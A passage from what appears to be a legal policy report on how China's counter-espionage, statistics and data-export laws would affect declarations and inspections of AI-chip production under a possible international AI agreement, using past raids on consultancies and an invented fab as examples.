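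The Chinese government has disclosed very little about the accusation. In October 2024 a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, confirmed the arrest of a South Korean on suspicion of espionage but gave no details (Taipei Times, 2024). South Korean media say China accuses him of leaking chip information to South Korea while he worked at CXMT. They also report that he had noticed signs of South Korean chip technology reaching China and had told the National Intelligence Service, South Korea's spy agency. According to *국정원에 반도체 유출 알린 한국 기술자, 중국서 반간첩법으로 3년째 구금* (김, 2026), the Chinese authorities arrested him after confirming this contact.

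South Korea's spy agency says it is trying to free a detained South Korean but will not confirm who he is. It denies having offered Beijing intelligence on Taiwan in exchange, according to The Korea Times' *Spy agency denies offering China intel on Taiwan* (2026). The Korea Times' *S. Korea's spy agency denies report about China's alleged proposal* (2026) reports that in the first half of the year the agency considered trading information about another country's undercover agent, and that the negotiations are at a standstill.

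The case is weak evidence for the effect of the 2023 wording. The alleged recipient was a foreign intelligence service, so prosecutors could use the older clauses on spy organisations. The alleged leak also dates from his time at CXMT and may have happened before the revision took effect. But almost three years later he still does not know his sentence, and if the South Korean accounts are accurate, he did roughly what a whistleblower under an AI agreement would do by telling a foreign authority that something improper was happening in the Chinese chip industry.

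### Chip companies as intelligence targets

On 11 September 2026 MOFCOM invoked the Counter-Espionage Law in defence of Chinese companies. Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, had recently said that the United States was spying on China more widely and that Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) reports that a MOFCOM spokesperson demanded an end to the spying and said China had "the firm will and ample means" to punish illegal acts under this law and others.

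MOFCOM does not enforce the Counter-Espionage Law, and its statement did not change anyone's legal position. But Ellis's remark gives Chinese officials a concrete reason to distrust an inspection whose results will reach Washington. The public dispute could also hurt an engineer in court, because a judge might now be quicker to decide that someone working in a fab should have known that chip data bore on national security.

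On 21 November 2026 the New York Times reported that the MSS, which enforces the law, had set up a working group on advanced chips under its minister, Chen Yixin. According to The Hitavada's summary of the report, *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026), the ministry's campaign has run for at least two years. The group reportedly helps Chinese companies buy and smuggle restricted chips, and gathers intelligence on the industry and its supply chains. The Times relied on serving and former officials from Asia, the United States and Europe, so the evidence is second-hand. But 陳 (2026), in *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年*, notes that Chen wrote in a Communist Party journal in April about an "anti-blockade" struggle to obtain key technologies.

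If the report is right, the MSS would have a conflict of interest over the declaration, because it would be judging the risks of a disclosure that could expose its own work. Anyone who knew how many AI chips Chinese fabs produced could compare that total with the computing power Chinese companies use, and estimate how much of that power depends on imported chips, including smuggled ones.

### Three people under the same law

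Suppose the government approves the sample declaration in writing and an MIIT official then files it with an international body. The figures concern national security and the recipient is foreign, but the official is not providing them illegally. The approval covers only the contents of that version, so if the official also named a military buyer it had left out, disclosing the name could be illegal.

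A fab engineer has a harder job, because conversation is difficult to approve in advance. Suppose an inspector asks why the fab finished 10,000 wafers but has test results for only 9,600, and the engineer replies that a faulty machine ruined the other 400. That answer is safe if the approval covers interviews about wafer counts. If the inspector then asks how the fab solved the problem and the engineer describes a process change, that answer is probably outside the approval, and it is much more valuable to a foreign competitor.

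To punish the engineer under the information clause, state security officers would also have to show that the engineer colluded with the inspector, or acted on the inspector's instructions or for money. They would struggle to show this if Chinese officials had arranged the interview and sat through it. The engineer could still be prosecuted under the Criminal Law for illegally supplying intelligence abroad, an offence that does not require collusion. Inspectors could lower the risk by submitting questions beforehand, paying no fees and letting an official stop an answer. But an engineer is unlikely to reveal cheating with a government official in the room.

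An engineer who reports a false declaration has almost no protection. If the engineer told the international body about the 60,000 missing chips, the authorities could treat this as illegal provision, because the information would go to a foreign institution without approval and would probably concern national security. The law protects people who report espionage or complain about abuses by state security officers, but it provides no defence for exposing a breach of an international agreement. The engineer could report the missing chips to a Chinese ministry instead, but this would be pointless, and possibly dangerous, if the government had ordered the deception.

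China could protect such a whistleblower without rewriting Article 4. If the Standing Committee passed a law making reports to the international body legal, the engineer would no longer be "illegally" providing information. The Criminal Law offence contains the same word, so the change could help there too. A ministry's measure would probably not be enough, because it ranks below the State Secrets Law. The new statute would also have to specify who may receive the report. An engineer who gave the same evidence to a foreign intelligence agency would still come under the clauses on spy organisations, where permission to provide information is not a defence.

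## The raids on Mintz, Bain and Capvision in 2023

In spring 2023 Chinese authorities entered the offices of three firms that gather information about Chinese companies for paying clients, many of them foreign. Mintz Group checks the background of companies and their owners, Bain & Company advises on strategy, and Capvision connects clients with paid industry experts. All three visits came before the revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July, so its wider definition of espionage cannot have been their legal basis. When the authorities named a law, they named an older one. The only published penalty against any of the firms was imposed under rules for statistical surveys, which could also apply to a foreigner who sent a Chinese fab a questionnaire about its output.

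### Mintz

The authorities raided Mintz's Beijing office on the afternoon of 20 March 2023, closed it and detained its five employees, all of them Chinese. Someone at the New York firm gave Reuters the date. The firm's local lawyers said the authorities were holding the five incommunicado outside Beijing, according to the Reuters report, which ThePrint carried. Mintz said on 24 March that it had received no legal notice and was licensed to do business in China, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *US due diligence firm Mintz Group says 5 Chinese staff in Beijing* (2023). On 27 March, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the firm was "suspected of illegal operations" but gave no details, as RTHK's *US firm under investigation for illegal operations* (2023) reports.

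In July the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Statistics gave a more specific reason, finding that Mintz had carried out 37 "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval between March 2019 and July 2022. The bureau confiscated 5.34 million yuan of illegal income from Mintz and fined it the same amount, according to Insurance Journal (2023). CNN (2023) puts the total at 10.69 million yuan, about $1.5 million, and reports that the bureau also ordered Mintz to stop the investigations.

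The sum matches a formula in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Regulations for the Implementation of the Statistics Law* (2017). Under Article 54, the authorities confiscate the income from an illegal foreign-related survey. If that income is at least 500,000 yuan, they also impose a fine of one to three times the amount. Mintz was fined at the lowest multiple, an amount equal to the income. Its business licence did not authorise the surveys, which need a separate permit.

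The fine does not explain the detentions, because Article 54 provides for fines and the loss of permits, and mentions criminal liability only where the conduct is also a crime. CNN translates the foreign ministry's accusation as "illegal business operations", the name of an economic offence in the Criminal Law, but the authorities do not appear to have announced a conviction. *China frees Mintz employees as it woos top global companies* (Wong, 2025) reports that on 25 March 2025 Mintz confirmed the release of all five, without saying when they had been freed. Premier Li Qiang had addressed a gathering of foreign executives in Beijing two days earlier, and Wong describes the release as an apparent effort to win over foreign companies.

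According to Michigan Public (2025), it was still unclear at that point what statistics Mintz had collected, which makes the case hard to use as a precedent. If the 37 projects involved questionnaires to many companies, the bureau applied the rules largely as written. But if they were ordinary background checks on single companies, the bureau interprets "survey" broadly enough to cover almost any research for a foreign client.

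### Bain

Much less is known about Bain. In late April 2023 the firm confirmed that the authorities had questioned staff in its Shanghai office and said it was "cooperating as appropriate", according to the BBC's *China police question staff at US firm Bain & Company*. CBS News' *Authorities in China question staff at U.S. consulting firm Bain & Company* cites unnamed sources who told the Financial Times that police had arrived unannounced about two weeks earlier and taken phones and computers, but had detained nobody.

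Bain did not say what the police wanted. The Chinese authorities do not appear to have named a law, a suspicion or a penalty, so the case gives almost no indication of which kinds of research are illegal. But it shows that the police can obtain a firm's files without any public explanation, which is a serious problem for a consultancy that has promised its clients confidentiality.

### Capvision

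Capvision received far more publicity. On 8 May 2023 Chinese television broadcast two reports on the firm, which has headquarters in Shanghai and New York. The East is Read's *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision* translates both. State security officers had entered its offices in Shanghai, Beijing, Suzhou and Shenzhen simultaneously. In Suzhou they brought along the market regulator and the city's statistics bureau, questioned staff and inspected items on the premises. Consulting.us' *Capvision targeted in Chinese crackdown on foreign consultancies* (2023) adds that the footage showed police seizing computers in Shanghai. Neither broadcast mentioned arrests of Capvision's own staff.

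Capvision's database listed more than 300,000 experts, and interviews with them, mostly by telephone, made up 80% of its business. The national broadcaster CCTV reported that Capvision made its experts sign a clause that left them responsible for keeping secrets, and then paid them more if they hesitated to answer.

CCTV's main example was Han, a senior researcher at a large state-owned enterprise who began consulting for Capvision in 2015. In his third consultation, he refused to tell a client a product's cost, profit margin and total profit because he considered them trade secrets. A Capvision employee then phoned him and offered to double the fee if he filled in a form. Han went on to do more than a hundred consultations, over 60% of them for overseas clients, and downloaded nearly 5,000 files from his employer's network. A court sentenced him to six years in prison for stealing, spying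 out and illegally providing state secrets and intelligence to foreign parties.

After an appraisal, the secrecy authorities found that Han had stolen and provided three state secrets, 13 pieces of intelligence and 18 trade secrets. Most of the items were therefore not classified, although CCTV did not explain how much each category contributed to the sentence. The offence matches Article 111 of the Criminal Law, and Han's six-year sentence is near the bottom of the article's normal range.

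The question Han first refused to answer would be just as sensitive in a fab, because the cost of a chip can reveal the yield. Suppose the invented fab spends 60,000 yuan on each wafer. With 60 candidate chips per wafer and a 50% yield, it gets 30 working chips at 2,000 yuan each. A client who knew the cost of a wafer and the number of candidates could calculate the yield by asking an engineer only what a working chip costs.

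CCTV's second example was Lei, who had worked at a defence company. In July 2020 he took part in a consultation on a conferencing platform that Capvision did not control. The client asked about the inventory of a type of military aircraft, and Lei answered. The appraisal found that he had disclosed six state secrets. CCTV reported that he had been charged, but not whether a court had convicted him.

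CCTV's account is one-sided, since the police and the accused did most of the talking and Capvision's management did not appear. On 10 May the company said that its failings had "caused serious harm to national security" and promised to set up a compliance management committee, according to AFP's *Police raids 'wake-up call' for China-based consultancies* (2023). This admission adds little to the evidence, because a company in that position could hardly have said anything else. The broadcasts reported that state security had "dealt with" Capvision but named no fine. The Wire China's *The Consultant Crackdown* (2023) notes that the firm's investors included prominent people and companies with links to the state, but these connections evidently did not protect it.

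The Suzhou officer in the second broadcast cited the Counter-Espionage Law, then still in its 2014 version. Han was also convicted before the 2023 revision. Chinese prosecutors therefore did not need the revised wording to have someone imprisoned for answering a consultant's questions.

### Who may survey a Chinese fab

The rules used against Mintz apply to a much wider range of research than the espionage laws do. Article 52 of the Statistics Law, as amended in 2024, requires foreign organisations and individuals to get approval before conducting statistical surveys in China. The 2017 regulations also require them to hire a qualified institution in China to do the work. A provincial statistics bureau can license an institution to work in its own province, and the National Bureau of Statistics licenses those that work in several provinces.

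The National Bureau of Statistics of China still cites its *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004) in its approval rules. The measures define a survey as foreign-related if a foreign party commissions it, pays for it, takes part in it or receives the results. A Chinese consultancy with only Chinese staff therefore needs a licence if its report is going to a client in London.

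Under the measures, a market survey collects information on the performance and prospects of goods and commercial services, while a social survey collects other "social information" by questionnaire, interview, observation or any other means. A licensed institution can carry out a market survey without further permission but needs approval for each social survey. It must submit the contract, the survey plan and the questionnaire, and the statistics bureau has 20 working days to decide, with a possible extension of ten.

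If a research firm in London wanted the invented fab to fill in the sample declaration, a licensed institution could probably ask the question about finished chips and their buyers, because it looks like market research. Capacity, wafer output and yield are harder to classify, because neither definition mentions production. The firm could argue that a wafer count is not social information and so falls outside the rules. That argument would be risky after the Mintz case, and the firm would be wise to use a licensed institution and apply for approval of the whole questionnaire. Visiting the fab to read its production records could count as observation.

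Article 54 allows a fine of up to 2 million yuan for an illegal survey that earns nothing or less than 500,000 yuan. An unpaid academic who emailed a form to ten fabs could in theory face a larger penalty than a consultant who earned 600,000 yuan and had to forfeit it and pay an equal fine.

Approval would not make the answers safe to disclose either. The measures forbid any survey that could lead to the theft, purchase or leak of state secrets or intelligence, and a statistics bureau cannot declassify a yield figure. Participation is voluntary, so the fab could also refuse. A 2026 regulation added a separate ban on unlawful supply-chain surveys.

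### When business questions become security cases

In April 2023, the month of the Bain visit, Chinese media publicised a case in which ordinary factory audits became a security matter. Li ran a Shenzhen consultancy that checked supply chains for overseas companies. According to the account republished by the Institute of Metal Research, a state research institute, a foreign non-governmental organisation hired Li's firm and then asked for increasingly detailed checks of Chinese factories for forced labour linked to Xinjiang. The account accused the organisation of gathering material to justify sanctions. South China Morning Post's *China punishes citizens for sharing information on Xinjiang, top security body reveals* reports that China had already used its counter-espionage laws against citizens who gave overseas organisations documents about the region.

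A survey of fabs could provoke the same accusation, because the United States could use production figures to tighten its export controls. The client's purpose may therefore matter as much as how sensitive the figures are.

A case from the rare-earth industry, whose metals China treats as strategic, is an even closer parallel. After a meeting on bids for purchases and stockpiling, an employee of a foreign metals firm's Shanghai branch asked Cheng, deputy general manager of a rare-earth company, who had won. Cheng did not refuse, and the employee later paid him for details of China's rare-earth purchases, stockpiles and mandatory state plans, according to an April 2024 CCTV report translated into Japanese by the trade-control centre CISTEC. South China Morning Post's *Chinese spy agency says foreign agents targeting rare earth and food technology* reports that Cheng received eleven and a half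 years in prison for illegally providing state secrets and for bribery. The buyer was a company in the same industry and had an obvious commercial interest in the figures.

The MSS still targets paid consulting. On 22 June 2026 it published the case of Zhang, a defence researcher who had worked on a classified project as a doctoral student and then moved to a university abroad. There he met Bu, who claimed to be a project manager at an investment consultancy and offered him well-paid work as an adviser. According to Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* (2026), the questions began with academic topics and gradually moved to his earlier research, and he disclosed some internal information. After he returned to China and joined a defence institute, a question about the core components of some equipment made him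 suspicious. He refused to continue and later told his employer.

The MSS concluded that Bu and a colleague worked for a foreign intelligence service. It took no action against Zhang because he had reported the contact himself, had not known who they were, had cut them off and had caused no serious harm. The client was an intelligence service and the subject was defence, so the case does not show that the MSS objects to every paid interview. But given the advice to other employees, an engineer at a fab who received a consultant's call would have good reason to report it.

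### Less information for foreign clients

The raids reduced the supply of commercial research on China, though it is hard to say by how much. Mintz closed its Beijing and Hong Kong operations. Bain offered some staff in China six months of leave on 30% of base pay. The police visit may not have been the reason, since Consulting.us notes a similar arrangement in the United States, where demand for consulting had fallen.

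Foreign users were losing access to Chinese databases at about the same time. CNN reports restrictions on overseas access to Wind, which supplies financial data, and Consulting.us mentions restrictions on public databases, academic databases and real-time supply-chain data. Neither attributes the restrictions to the raids. For anyone estimating chip output from abroad, company records and shipment data were becoming harder to get while the people who could explain them were becoming more reluctant to talk.

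Uncertainty about the limits probably made the effect worse. Eric Zheng, president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, asked the authorities to define more clearly where companies could carry out due diligence, according to SHRM. A consultancy that does not know what the law allows will tend to turn down any semiconductor project, even a lawful one.

The government defended the raids as ordinary regulation. The foreign ministry said the Capvision operation would promote the "sound development" of the consulting industry and protect China's security and development interests. Global Times' *China's penalties on Mintz Group in accordance with laws, regulations* argued that foreign companies simply had to obey Chinese law, and called for countermeasures against American economic containment. CCTV introduced its Capvision report with a similar complaint about Western countries. The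 licensing rules were real and Mintz may well have broken them, but Chinese state media regarded the market for business information as part of the conflict with the United States.

This would matter to an AI agreement even if inspectors never hired a consultant, because private estimates are a useful check on official declarations. If the invented fab declared 240,000 chips and an independent analyst had good reason to think it had made 300,000, the inspectors would know to examine that fab more closely. When fewer analysts can work in China, inspectors have to rely more on their own access.

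### An official declaration under the survey rules

In the three raids and the related cases, the authorities acted against people who gathered or sold information without the state's permission. None of the cases involved a ministry that chose to release a figure. Under Article 36 of the survey measures, surveys within a cooperation project between the Chinese government and a foreign government or international organisation follow other state provisions, which the measures do not specify. This exception would help the inspectors only if China had agreed to their work. An international body that commissioned a survey on its own would have to go through the ordinary procedure, and the bureau's application form for social surveys lists "international organisation" as a type of client.

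Article 28 of the Statistics Law, however, forbids anyone to give outsiders data from a statistical survey that could identify a single respondent, or to use such data for anything other than statistics. The government therefore could not simply give an inspector the capacity figure that the invented fab had reported in its regular statistical return. Even a national total could be a problem, because the 2017 regulations also protect tables that would let a reader work out who a respondent was. If only two companies in China made 7-nanometre chips, each could subtract its own output from the total and learn the other's.

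The State Council could avoid this by issuing a regulation that separately requires fabs to file the declaration with MIIT for the purposes of the agreement. The figures would then not come from a statistical survey, even if fabs copied the same numbers onto both forms.

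## The rules on sending data abroad

Figures not classified as secret can still need clearance before they leave China. Data law sorts unclassified data into three grades (general, important and core), and a company may send important data abroad only after a security assessment by the CAC. The published criteria for important data probably cover the invented fab's yield and test records, and they could cover its other figures too. But the fab can generally export the figures without an assessment until a regulator identifies them as important. Article 36 of the Data Security Law separately restricts sending data of any grade to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body.

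### The three grades

The Data Security Law of 2021 requires the state to grade data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm a leak or misuse would cause. A national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, has provided working definitions since October 2024, which Huld translates in *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of "Important" Data*. Data is important if it is specific to certain fields, groups or regions, or reaches a certain precision and scale, and if its leak could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety. Core data has wider coverage or greater precision, scale or depth, and its illegal use could directly affect political security. Everything else is general data, which normally includes data that affects only the company holding it.

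The standard also has a grid for choosing the grade, which appears in a Japanese translation by CISTEC.

| What a leak would harm | Ordinary harm | Serious harm | Especially serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Important | Core | Core |
| The economy | General | Important | Core |
| Social order or the public interest | General | Important | Core |
| Only a company or an individual | General | General | General |

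The grade can depend on which row an official applies. Suppose an official thinks that knowing the fab's yield would help Washington a little in tightening its export controls. The yield is important data if the official treats this as harm to national security, but if the official sees only an economic loss, that loss would have to be serious for the yield to qualify.

A company that breaks the rules on core data faces a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan, and prosecution if the breach is a crime. One fab's monthly count is unlikely to be classed as core data. A national total of AI chips is more likely to be, because the standard grades data partly by how much of a field it covers and by what separate figures reveal when combined.

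### Criteria that could catch a fab's output

An annex to the standard lists 18 factors, any one of which can make data important. One covers data that reflects China's strategic reserves, emergency mobilisation or fighting capability, and its examples explicitly include the production capacity and stockpiles of strategic materials.

It is unclear whether AI chips count as strategic materials. The Beijing city government's reference rules, issued in May 2026, list oil, gas and farm products as strategic materials and put electronics under industry, which suggests that officials mainly have bulk commodities in mind. But strategic materials are only an example of what the factor covers, and an official worried about wartime supply could apply it to chips.

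Other factors fit a fab better. One covers data that bears on China's technological strength, its international competitiveness or export-controlled goods, with examples such as circuit layouts, key parameters, experimental data and inspection reports. Yield and test results closely resemble these examples. Another covers unpublished statistics and the trade secrets of key companies, if they reflect conditions in an important part of the economy or affect industrial competitiveness. A leading fab's wafer count could qualify. A third covers production and trade data on special items, if others could use the data to impose discriminatory restrictions on China. An official who opposed the declaration would probably cite this factor first, since Beijing regards the American chip controls as discriminatory.

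Industry also has its own guidelines, YD/T 4981-2024, which a state research centre released in August 2025, according to MLex's *China unveils new standards for identifying important data in industrial sector* (2025). They apply to 20 sectors, including electronics. *An Overview of the Developments in China's Data Security and Important Data* (Zhou, Gao and Zhao, 2026) describes the main criteria. Data is important if it bears on national security, on industrial competitiveness or supply chains, or on the core technology, designs and production processes of export-controlled products. Unclassified data that officials use to produce classified material also counts. So if MIIT added the fabs' figures together and classified the total, each fab's own figure could become important data.

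Beijing's reference rules are the best public indication of the criteria specific to electronics. They refer electronics companies to the industrial guidelines and add examples, including advanced technology for designing and manufacturing integrated circuits, design data for major computing equipment, and the domestic share of important electronic components and equipment. Most of this concerns how companies make chips, and a wafer count reveals very little about that. The fab could therefore argue that its capacity and wafer output fall outside the electronics criteria.

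It would have more trouble with the criteria on supply chains. SESEC, a European standardisation project in China, reported that the draft guidelines covered information on supply and demand and on the distribution of suppliers and users, for components that affect supply-chain security. If the final text kept that wording, it could easily cover a list of who bought 300,000 AI chips.

To apply the guidelines, the fab would first have its research, production and operations teams inventory their data. It would compare each type with the criteria and draw up a preliminary list of important data. Its business, security and legal staff would review the list, and the fab would then file it with the regulator. Under the data-export measures of Shanghai, where SMIC has its headquarters, local regulators organise this work, compile a catalogue and file it with the national body that coordinates data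 security.

Both documents are recommended standards, which rank well below a statute or a ministry's measures. China could therefore easily change them if it wanted to exempt a declaration. But regulators use them to decide which data is important, so the fab could not safely ignore them in the meantime.

### Data that no regulator has identified

Under Article 2 of the CAC's 2024 provisions on cross-border data flows, a company does not have to apply for an assessment of important data unless an authority has told it that the data is important or has publicly designated the data as important. The CAC repeated this rule in a May 2025 Q&A. According to Zhou and colleagues, it added that it would not penalise companies for illegally exporting important data if they transferred data that had not been identified in either way.

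This protects the fab from having to guess, but the fab must still go through the identification process. The CAC also promised not to penalise companies for failing to identify important data, but only where their sector has no standards and no authority has told them to identify it. Industry now has standards, so the fab would have to check its figures and file a list, although it could generally keep exporting the data until a regulator confirmed an entry on the list.

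A regulator might also argue that the published guidelines already designate the data, but the argument would be weak because the guidelines set out criteria and do not name particular companies' figures. Some practitioners still advise caution. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) says that data on manufacturing chokepoints and key technology components is "highly likely to be deemed important data", if it is not already a state secret, and that exporting it without approval is likely to lead to enforcement.

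Companies have an incentive not to ask regulators whether they hold important data. Once a regulator agrees that a company does, it must keep that data on systems with a higher security rating and report on a yearly audit, according to DLA Piper's *China's Free Trade Zone Negative Lists* (2026). The firm adds that each export of that data then needs approval from both the data regulator and the industry's own regulator, which for a fab is MIIT. Since August 2026, a measure from the CAC, MIIT and the police ministry has also required holders of important data to assess their security risks every year.

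The exemption suits a fab that sends routine figures to a foreign customer, but it is much less useful for a formal declaration, which MIIT would certainly know about. According to Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Further Clarifications on Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules* (2025), if the ministry notified the fab that its yield was important data, the fab would have two months to apply for an assessment and would have to stop sending the figure abroad until the assessment was over. A notification could therefore interrupt declarations that had been running for a year.

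### The security assessment

The CAC's assessment measures, in force since September 2022, set out the procedure:

1. The fab assesses the risks of the export itself and draws up a legal agreement with the foreign recipient.
2. It applies through the CAC's provincial office, which has five working days to check that the documents are complete.
3. The national CAC has seven working days to decide whether to accept the application.
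4. The CAC reviews the export together with the relevant ministries and specialist bodies. It has 45 working days, but can take longer if the case is complex or the fab has to correct its documents.
5. If the fab disagrees with the result, it has 15 working days to request a second review, which is final.

Without an extension or a second review, the official stages take up to 57 working days, or about 80 calendar days. The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues would have countries update their chip registers at least every 90 days, so a fab that started its application on the first day of that period might only just meet the deadline.

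Later declarations would be quicker because the fab would not need a new assessment each month. An approval lasts three years and can cover repeated transfers. The fab would have to reapply if the purpose, scope or type of data changed substantially, or if a change in the recipient's handling of the data or in foreign law affected security. If inspectors first collected wafer counts and later wanted test results as well, the fab would probably need a new assessment.

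The CAC can extend an approval for another three years. According to Hunton's *China Publishes Official Q&A on Administrative Policies for Cross-Border Data Transfers*, the purpose, scope and recipient must stay the same, and the volume of important data must not grow by more than 20%. The limit appears to apply to the volume of data, so making more chips should not by itself exceed it, but a fab that reported twice as many production lines could.

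The reviewers consider whether the export is lawful and necessary, how sensitive the data is, how well the recipient would protect it, and what effect the recipient country's laws might have. They also examine the agreement with the recipient, which must restrict onward transfers. The draft by Scher and colleagues would face the same problem here as under the secrecy rules, because the CAC would also have to assess the US government as a recipient.

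The published results are more encouraging. By March 2025 the CAC had completed 298 assessments, 44 of which involved important data, according to Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*. It rejected 7 of those 44 (15.9%). The 44 applications listed 509 items of important data, and the CAC cleared 325 of them (63.9%).

Important data can therefore leave China fairly often, but these rates are a poor guide to a fab's chances. Companies choose what to submit, and many would not apply if they expected to fail. The CAC also did not break the results down by industry. A carmaker sending engineering data to its parent company has an ordinary business reason, whereas the invented fab would be sending production figures to a body that might use them to limit its output.

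### Regional lists and the planned national standards

Since 2024 the CAC has allowed free trade zones to publish "negative lists" of data that still needs clearance for export. Companies in the sectors a list covers can send all other data abroad without an assessment. Reed Smith's *Data policies for free trade zones* counted ten provincial-level zones with lists in 2026, and Beijing and Shanghai have extended their lists citywide.

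None of these lists appears to have a section for chip manufacturing. Beijing's covers nine industries, including cars, medical devices and AI training data. Shanghai's covers reinsurance, shipping, commerce and meteorology. Jiangsu is another centre of the chip industry, but its list covers only pharmaceuticals, according to Huld's *The "Negative Lists" Easing Data Export in China's FTZs*. Tianjin organises its list by theme and includes data on export-controlled items, so the list could cover some chip technology without naming the industry.

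Under Beijing's measures, companies in unlisted sectors must still follow the ordinary national rules on sending data abroad, and the lists do not cover core data. The Export Control Law and the Foreign Trade Law govern technical data on export-controlled items. If the fab's wafer logs contained controlled technology, the fab could therefore need a licence from MOFCOM as well as clearance from the CAC.

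In its section on trade and logistics, Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* treats certain customs data on leading companies in chip manufacturing, AI and other strategic industries as important. The entry applies to a business that handles a quarter of such a company's import and export records in a year, or more than 1,000 of its customs declarations. Inspectors might want those records to check a fab's declared production against the equipment and material it had bought, and sending them abroad could require an assessment.

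The same list treats much of the management data of ports and other logistics hubs as important, but exempts whatever listed companies disclose in their annual reports. A chip list could apply the same exemption to capacity figures.

A recent plan may make such a list more likely. On 22 June 2026 MOFCOM, the finance ministry and the state planning commission published a plan to develop national standards for identifying important data in manufacturing and several other industries. MLex's *China to narrow data-export restrictions with granular negative lists* (2026) reports that the plan also allows more detailed lists, down to individual data fields. MLex's summary does not mention semiconductors, though manufacturing could cover them. Field-level rules would suit a declaration well, because officials could classify annual capacity as general data and yield by process generation as important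 data.

### Article 36 and foreign law enforcement

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Managing IP's *Chinese guidelines for security assessments of outbound data transfers* mentions this approval alongside the security assessment, and a fab might need both. Because Article 36 covers all data, a fab could be free to send a general-grade capacity figure to a customer abroad but need approval to give it to a foreign prosecutor.

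The usual fine for a company is 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million if the consequences are serious. Managers and other staff directly responsible can also be fined. For industrial data, the approval would most likely come from MIIT, whose 2023 data-security measures similarly ban giving data to foreign industrial enforcement bodies without the ministry's permission.

An international inspectorate that China had joined would probably not be a "foreign law-enforcement body" on a literal reading of Article 36, though the point is arguable. The Chinese text uses *waiguo*, which normally means belonging to a foreign country. Lawmakers tend to use *jingwai*, meaning outside the territory, when they want to include every kind of outsider, as in the Counter-Espionage Law. The inspectorate would belong to its members jointly, and it would have no power to arrest or fine anyone in China.

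The argument for the opposite view is that inspectors check whether a fab has broken the rules, and their findings could lead to sanctions. In Chinese usage, "law enforcement" also covers administrative regulators, as MIIT's measures show. An official could also argue that giving data to an inspectorate that must share it with Washington amounts to giving it to American enforcement agencies. The literal reading seems to me to fit the wording better, but a fab should not rely on it without written confirmation from MIIT.

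The rules are clearer for inspectors sent by a foreign government. Article 36 almost certainly applies if they work for an agency that enforces export controls.

The article also requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data under Chinese law and the treaties and agreements that China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A treaty on AI could therefore give MIIT a legal ground, and perhaps a duty, to approve an inspector's request. Reciprocity could serve the same purpose without a full treaty, for example if American fabs accepted Chinese inspectors on equal terms.

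But the reference to treaties does not remove the need for approval, because it guides the authorities, and the ban on fabs and their employees has no exception for treaties. The Personal Information Protection Law lets companies follow a treaty's own conditions for sending personal data abroad, but the Data Security Law has no matching provision for important data. It is unclear how far a treaty would override the statute anyway, because the rank of treaties in Chinese law is unsettled.

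The simplest solution would be a standing approval. When the agreement took effect, MIIT could authorise every declared fab to give specified records to the inspectorate, so that fabs would not have to apply before each visit. Article 36 does not prescribe a form for the approval, so this should not require amending the law.

### The sample declaration under the data rules

Installed capacity is again the easiest item to disclose. The figure of 12,500 wafers a month reveals no manufacturing technology, and if the fab had already published it, the factor for unpublished statistics would not apply. The definition of important data takes precision into account, so a range of 10,000 to 15,000 wafers would be safer still. The main risk is that an official treats advanced chips as a strategic material.

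The wafer output is harder to classify, and MIIT could reasonably put it in either grade. A count of 10,000 wafers looks like an ordinary business figure, but the label "all 7-nanometre" connects it with China's competitiveness and with foreign export controls. The fab could not hide the declaration from the ministry, so it would do best to ask for a written decision beforehand and, if necessary, apply for an assessment.

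Yield is probably important data, because it resembles the key parameters and test data listed in the national standard. The CAC could still clear it for transfer abroad, but the fab would have to explain why the inspectorate needed the exact number and how it would keep the number from competitors. Leaving yield off the form would not help if it could be worked out from the other counts, because the standard also applies to combined data.

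The total of 300,000 finished chips raises much the same issues as the wafer count, but the buyers' identities are more sensitive. The national standard covers data that hackers could use to attack important targets, and its examples include lists of sensitive customers, such as government and defence-industry bodies, and undisclosed purchases of products and services. An official could well regard the state-owned telecoms operator that bought 100,000 chips as such a target. Declaring the buyers only as "one cloud company and one telecoms company" would lower the risk, but inspectors would then need another way to find the chips.

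On-site access is easy under the export rules. The CAC's 2022 questions and answers treated data stored in China as exported if foreigners could access it, which seemed to threaten any inspection. In October 2025 the CAC clarified that it depends on where they access the data. According to Arnold & Porter, foreign staff who read data in mainland China without sending it abroad are not exporting it. Logging in from Vienna would count as an export.

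This suggests a different kind of declaration, in which the fab would send abroad only its total of 300,000 chips and let inspectors read the wafer counts, yield and test results in a room at the plant. The inspectors could check the total against these figures and report whether the records supported it. The detailed figures would stay in China, but the fab could no longer hide 60,000 good chips by claiming they had failed.

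Carrying the figures home or emailing them to headquarters would be an export, so the inspectors would have to leave their notes behind or have them cleared. They also could not ask colleagues abroad to analyse the raw records. Reading the data in China would not avoid Article 36, which depends on who receives the data and makes no exception for handovers inside the country. A reading room therefore works best for an international inspectorate, or for state inspectors with MIIT's approval. Secrecy clearance would be a separate matter.

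Wafer logs and door records may also contain personal data about the fab's staff. MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026) summarises the CAC's January 2026 questions and answers, which require a security assessment once a company has exported the data of more than a million people in a year, or sensitive data on more than 10,000. A single fab is unlikely to reach either number. But door records with fingerprints or face scans are sensitive, and exporting even a few would normally require a standard contract or a certification. The exemption for managing staff would not apply, because an inspection is not personnel management. The fab could avoid most of these requirements by removing names and biometric data before the inspectors arrived, unless the inspectors needed to know who was on shift when chips went missing.

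## The 2026 supply-chain security rules and the listing of TechInsights

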